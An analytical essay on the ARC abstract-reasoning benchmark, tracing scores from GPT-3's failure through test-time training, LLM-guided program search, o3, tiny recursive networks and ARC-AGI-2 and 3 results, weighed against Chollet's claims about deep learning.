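GPT-3's score of zero depended partly on the format of the puzzles. Cole and Osman cite an experiment by Camposampiero and colleagues in which GPT-3 solved 20% of the training tasks after the researchers translated the grids into verbal descriptions. The training tasks are the easier set, but some of the failure under direct prompting may still have come from reading grids as strings of digits.

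*Neural Abstract Reasoner*, a 2020 paper by Kolev, Georgiev and Penkov, reported 78.8% accuracy with a neural network on a subset of ARC tasks. The figure did not come from Kaggle's hidden test set, so it doesn't refute the claim that networks failed on the hidden tasks. A method that solved nearly 80% of ARC in general would also have won every contest of the next three years, but the record in early 2024 was still about 33%.

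### Training on the task at hand

Chollet and colleagues blamed the slow rise from 20% to 33% on a field that was making networks larger but not more general. They attributed most of the progress to better DSLs for program search. But they also credited the 33% to MindsAI, a team that began training neural networks on individual ARC tasks in 2023. Cole and Osman, who led that work, say an early version won the 2023 ARCathon, one of the contests that followed Kaggle's. A deep learning method had therefore overtaken hand-built search about three years after the 2020 contest, during the period that Chollet's team described as stagnant.

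The method is test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to solve. If a task has three pairs, the program sets one aside as a practice test with a known answer and keeps the other two as demonstrations. Repeating this for each pair gives three practice tasks. The program then makes variants of them by swapping colours and by rotating or reflecting all the grids together. A task with four colours allows 5,040 recolourings and eight orientations, so three practice tasks can become about 121,000. The network trains briefly on some of these and then attempts the real test.

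Cole and Osman combine this with voting. The network solves several rotated or reflected copies of the task, the program turns the answers back to the original orientation, and the most common answers become its guesses. Voting leaves the weights unchanged, so the researchers could measure how much the extra training added. They tested three sizes of LongT5, a language model from Google, on the hidden test set, with two guesses per test and two hours on a single graphics card. The scores are percentages:

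| Network | Frozen weights | Frozen weights and voting | Test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, all the training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The base network's rise from 13% to 39% is strong evidence for the claim about frozen networks, because the only difference is whether the weights could change. But the same table suggests that "impossible" is too strong. Frozen networks did better as they grew, and the large one reached 18% with voting, close to Wind's score, after seeing only a tenth of the training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues wrote that no frozen network that produces its answers directly had passed 11%, but their list of results includes 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on the other 100 secret tasks.

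Test-time training also did not remove the need for earlier training. It tripled the score of the base network, which had trained on the most puzzles, but raised the large network's score by less than half. Cole and Osman concluded that extensive earlier training on ARC-like puzzles was indispensable. Preparing for the general type of task evidently helped a great deal, even though the individual hidden tasks were new.

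In the 2024 contest, MindsAI reached 55.5% on the hidden tasks. Cole and Osman report 58% for their best version. The ARChitects also used test-time training and scored 53.5%. Brute-force search had kept improving too, but it no longer led. Agnis Liukis used it to reach 40%, about twice Wind's score, with one fewer guess per test. Each of these entries could use only about $10 worth of computing.

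Chollet and colleagues took the success of test-time training as support for their position, because the network had to adapt to each task before solving it. They described the method as related to program search, since it also recombines existing building blocks to fit the demonstrations. Cole and Osman drew the opposite conclusion because they define deep learning as a network together with its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They therefore see test-time training as a fuller use of deep learning.

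Much of this disagreement is about what counts as deep learning, since both sides accept that frozen networks did poorly. It becomes substantive when Chollet says that the limitation applies to all deep learning. MindsAI's network adapted through the field's ordinary training procedure, without searching through programs. The retraining that Mitchell had listed as a weakness took only about a minute per task in Cole and Osman's experiment. The 2024 results therefore refute Chollet's broad claim, at least as an explanation of why networks failed on ARC.

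### Networks that search or reason with frozen weights

A system can also adapt to a task without changing its network's weights. Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 2,000 Python programs for each task and checked them against the demonstrations. Jeremy Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write programs and improve them over several rounds. OpenAI's o1 and o3 do more of this adaptation internally, because the company trained them to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

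All scores below are for the semi-private evaluation set, the 100 secret tasks that Kaggle did not use in 2020. The o3 figures come from ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement.

| System | What it does during the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | answers directly | 5% |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search | writes and checks programs | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | answers directly | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Berman's search | writes and improves programs | 53.6% |
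| o1-preview | reasons, then answers | 18% |
| o3, within the $10,000 limit | reasons at length, then answers | 75.7% |
| o3, with about 172 times the computing | reasons at length, then answers | 87.5% |

The organisers allowed up to $10,000 per entry on this leaderboard, about a thousand times the budget of a Kaggle entry. The three models without an outside search or extended reasoning also had only one guess. Even so, GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 43% is too large for an extra guess to explain. The rise fits both Chollet's claim that a network has to do more than answer immediately and his 2019 advice to guide program search with learning.

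The o3 result is harder to reconcile with what Chollet and Knoop had said. In their October talk, they listed o1 among the approaches that could not beat ARC, and o3 took the same approach further. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) note in *PotARCin* that o3's training reportedly included public ARC training tasks, so it had practice with the format. But the semi-private tasks were new to it, and its weights did not change while it solved them.

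Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also count long reasoning as a form of adaptation. In *ARC Prize 2025*, they suggest treating a chain of reasoning as a program in natural language, which the model can extend and correct as it works. This is reasonable, since each step the model writes affects what it computes next. But it greatly narrows the earlier claim about frozen networks, which now applies only to a network that answers without intermediate work. Chollet could describe almost any successful solver as adapting, so further high scores can hardly count against his claim.

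### Very small networks

The 2025 ARC Prize contest gave two of its paper awards to work on networks far smaller than language models. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and an internal state. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the state repeatedly and then uses it to revise the draft. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and no training data except the puzzle it is solving. It starts each task with random weights and adjusts them to find the shortest description of the puzzle, on the theory that a short description will capture the rule. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a consumer graphics card.

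CompressARC solves half as many of these public tasks as Wind's program, but its method makes it important to the argument. It uses neither a large training set nor a search through programs, so it is direct evidence against the claim that no deep learning system can work out a new rule from a few examples. It is not evidence against the claim about frozen networks, because all of its learning happens during the test.

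### What the near-perfect scores leave open

By 2026 the best systems could solve most ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Favole and colleagues list a later system of Berman's that scored 79.6% at about $8.42 per task, and Beger and colleagues describe the benchmark as close to saturation. Any prediction that systems built on neural networks would stay near zero was therefore wrong. The scores are weaker evidence of how well these systems handle tasks unlike their training data, because ARC itself had become familiar material.

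After testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues inferred that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material. Their prompt presented the grids as arrays of digits and did not mention ARC or its colours, yet the model's reasoning used ARC's colours for the digits, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. They warned that public and hidden tasks may be similar enough for this training data to raise scores, but they could not say by how much.

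Beger and colleagues asked whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can use in other ways. They tested five leading models on the 400 public training tasks, where the models got 63–89% of the output grids right. The researchers then set five further tests on each task's rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- tell valid examples from invalid ones;
- invent a new example;
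- repair a faulty example;
- find an input that would produce a given output.

The models passed all five tests on 21–58% of the tasks, but on 1–8% of 50 new tasks written by the researchers. Requiring a model to pass all five tests explains part of the drop, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five 59% of the time if its failures were independent. The researchers also left a formal study of human performance to later work, and they mostly ran the models with little reasoning time. The experiment therefore supports the limited conclusion that a correct grid does not guarantee that the model has a rule it can reliably reuse.

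ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grid format but has harder tasks. The best Kaggle entry that year scored 24% on its private set, at 20 cents per task. ARC Prize (2025) verified a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that reached 54% at about $30 per task. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's offline contest with 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed 85%.

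One of the 2026 systems combines deep learning and program search, which the 2020 contest seemed to set against each other. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which copies of an open language model independently write and test programs, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running offline for twelve hours on four graphics cards. Because a neural network writes the programs, the system supports Chollet's advice to combine learning with program search much better than it supports his broad claim about deep learning.

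Search without a neural network has fallen well behind on these tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their search program scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combining it with the neural winner of 2025 gave 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard, so hand-built search probably still solves some tasks that this network misses.

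ARC-AGI-3 replaces static puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%, much like the deep learning entries of 2020. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model could carry notes forward as it played, so this result is compatible with Chollet's view that success requires adaptation. It also shows that a score below 1% on a new benchmark is weak evidence about what neural networks will be able to do a few months later.
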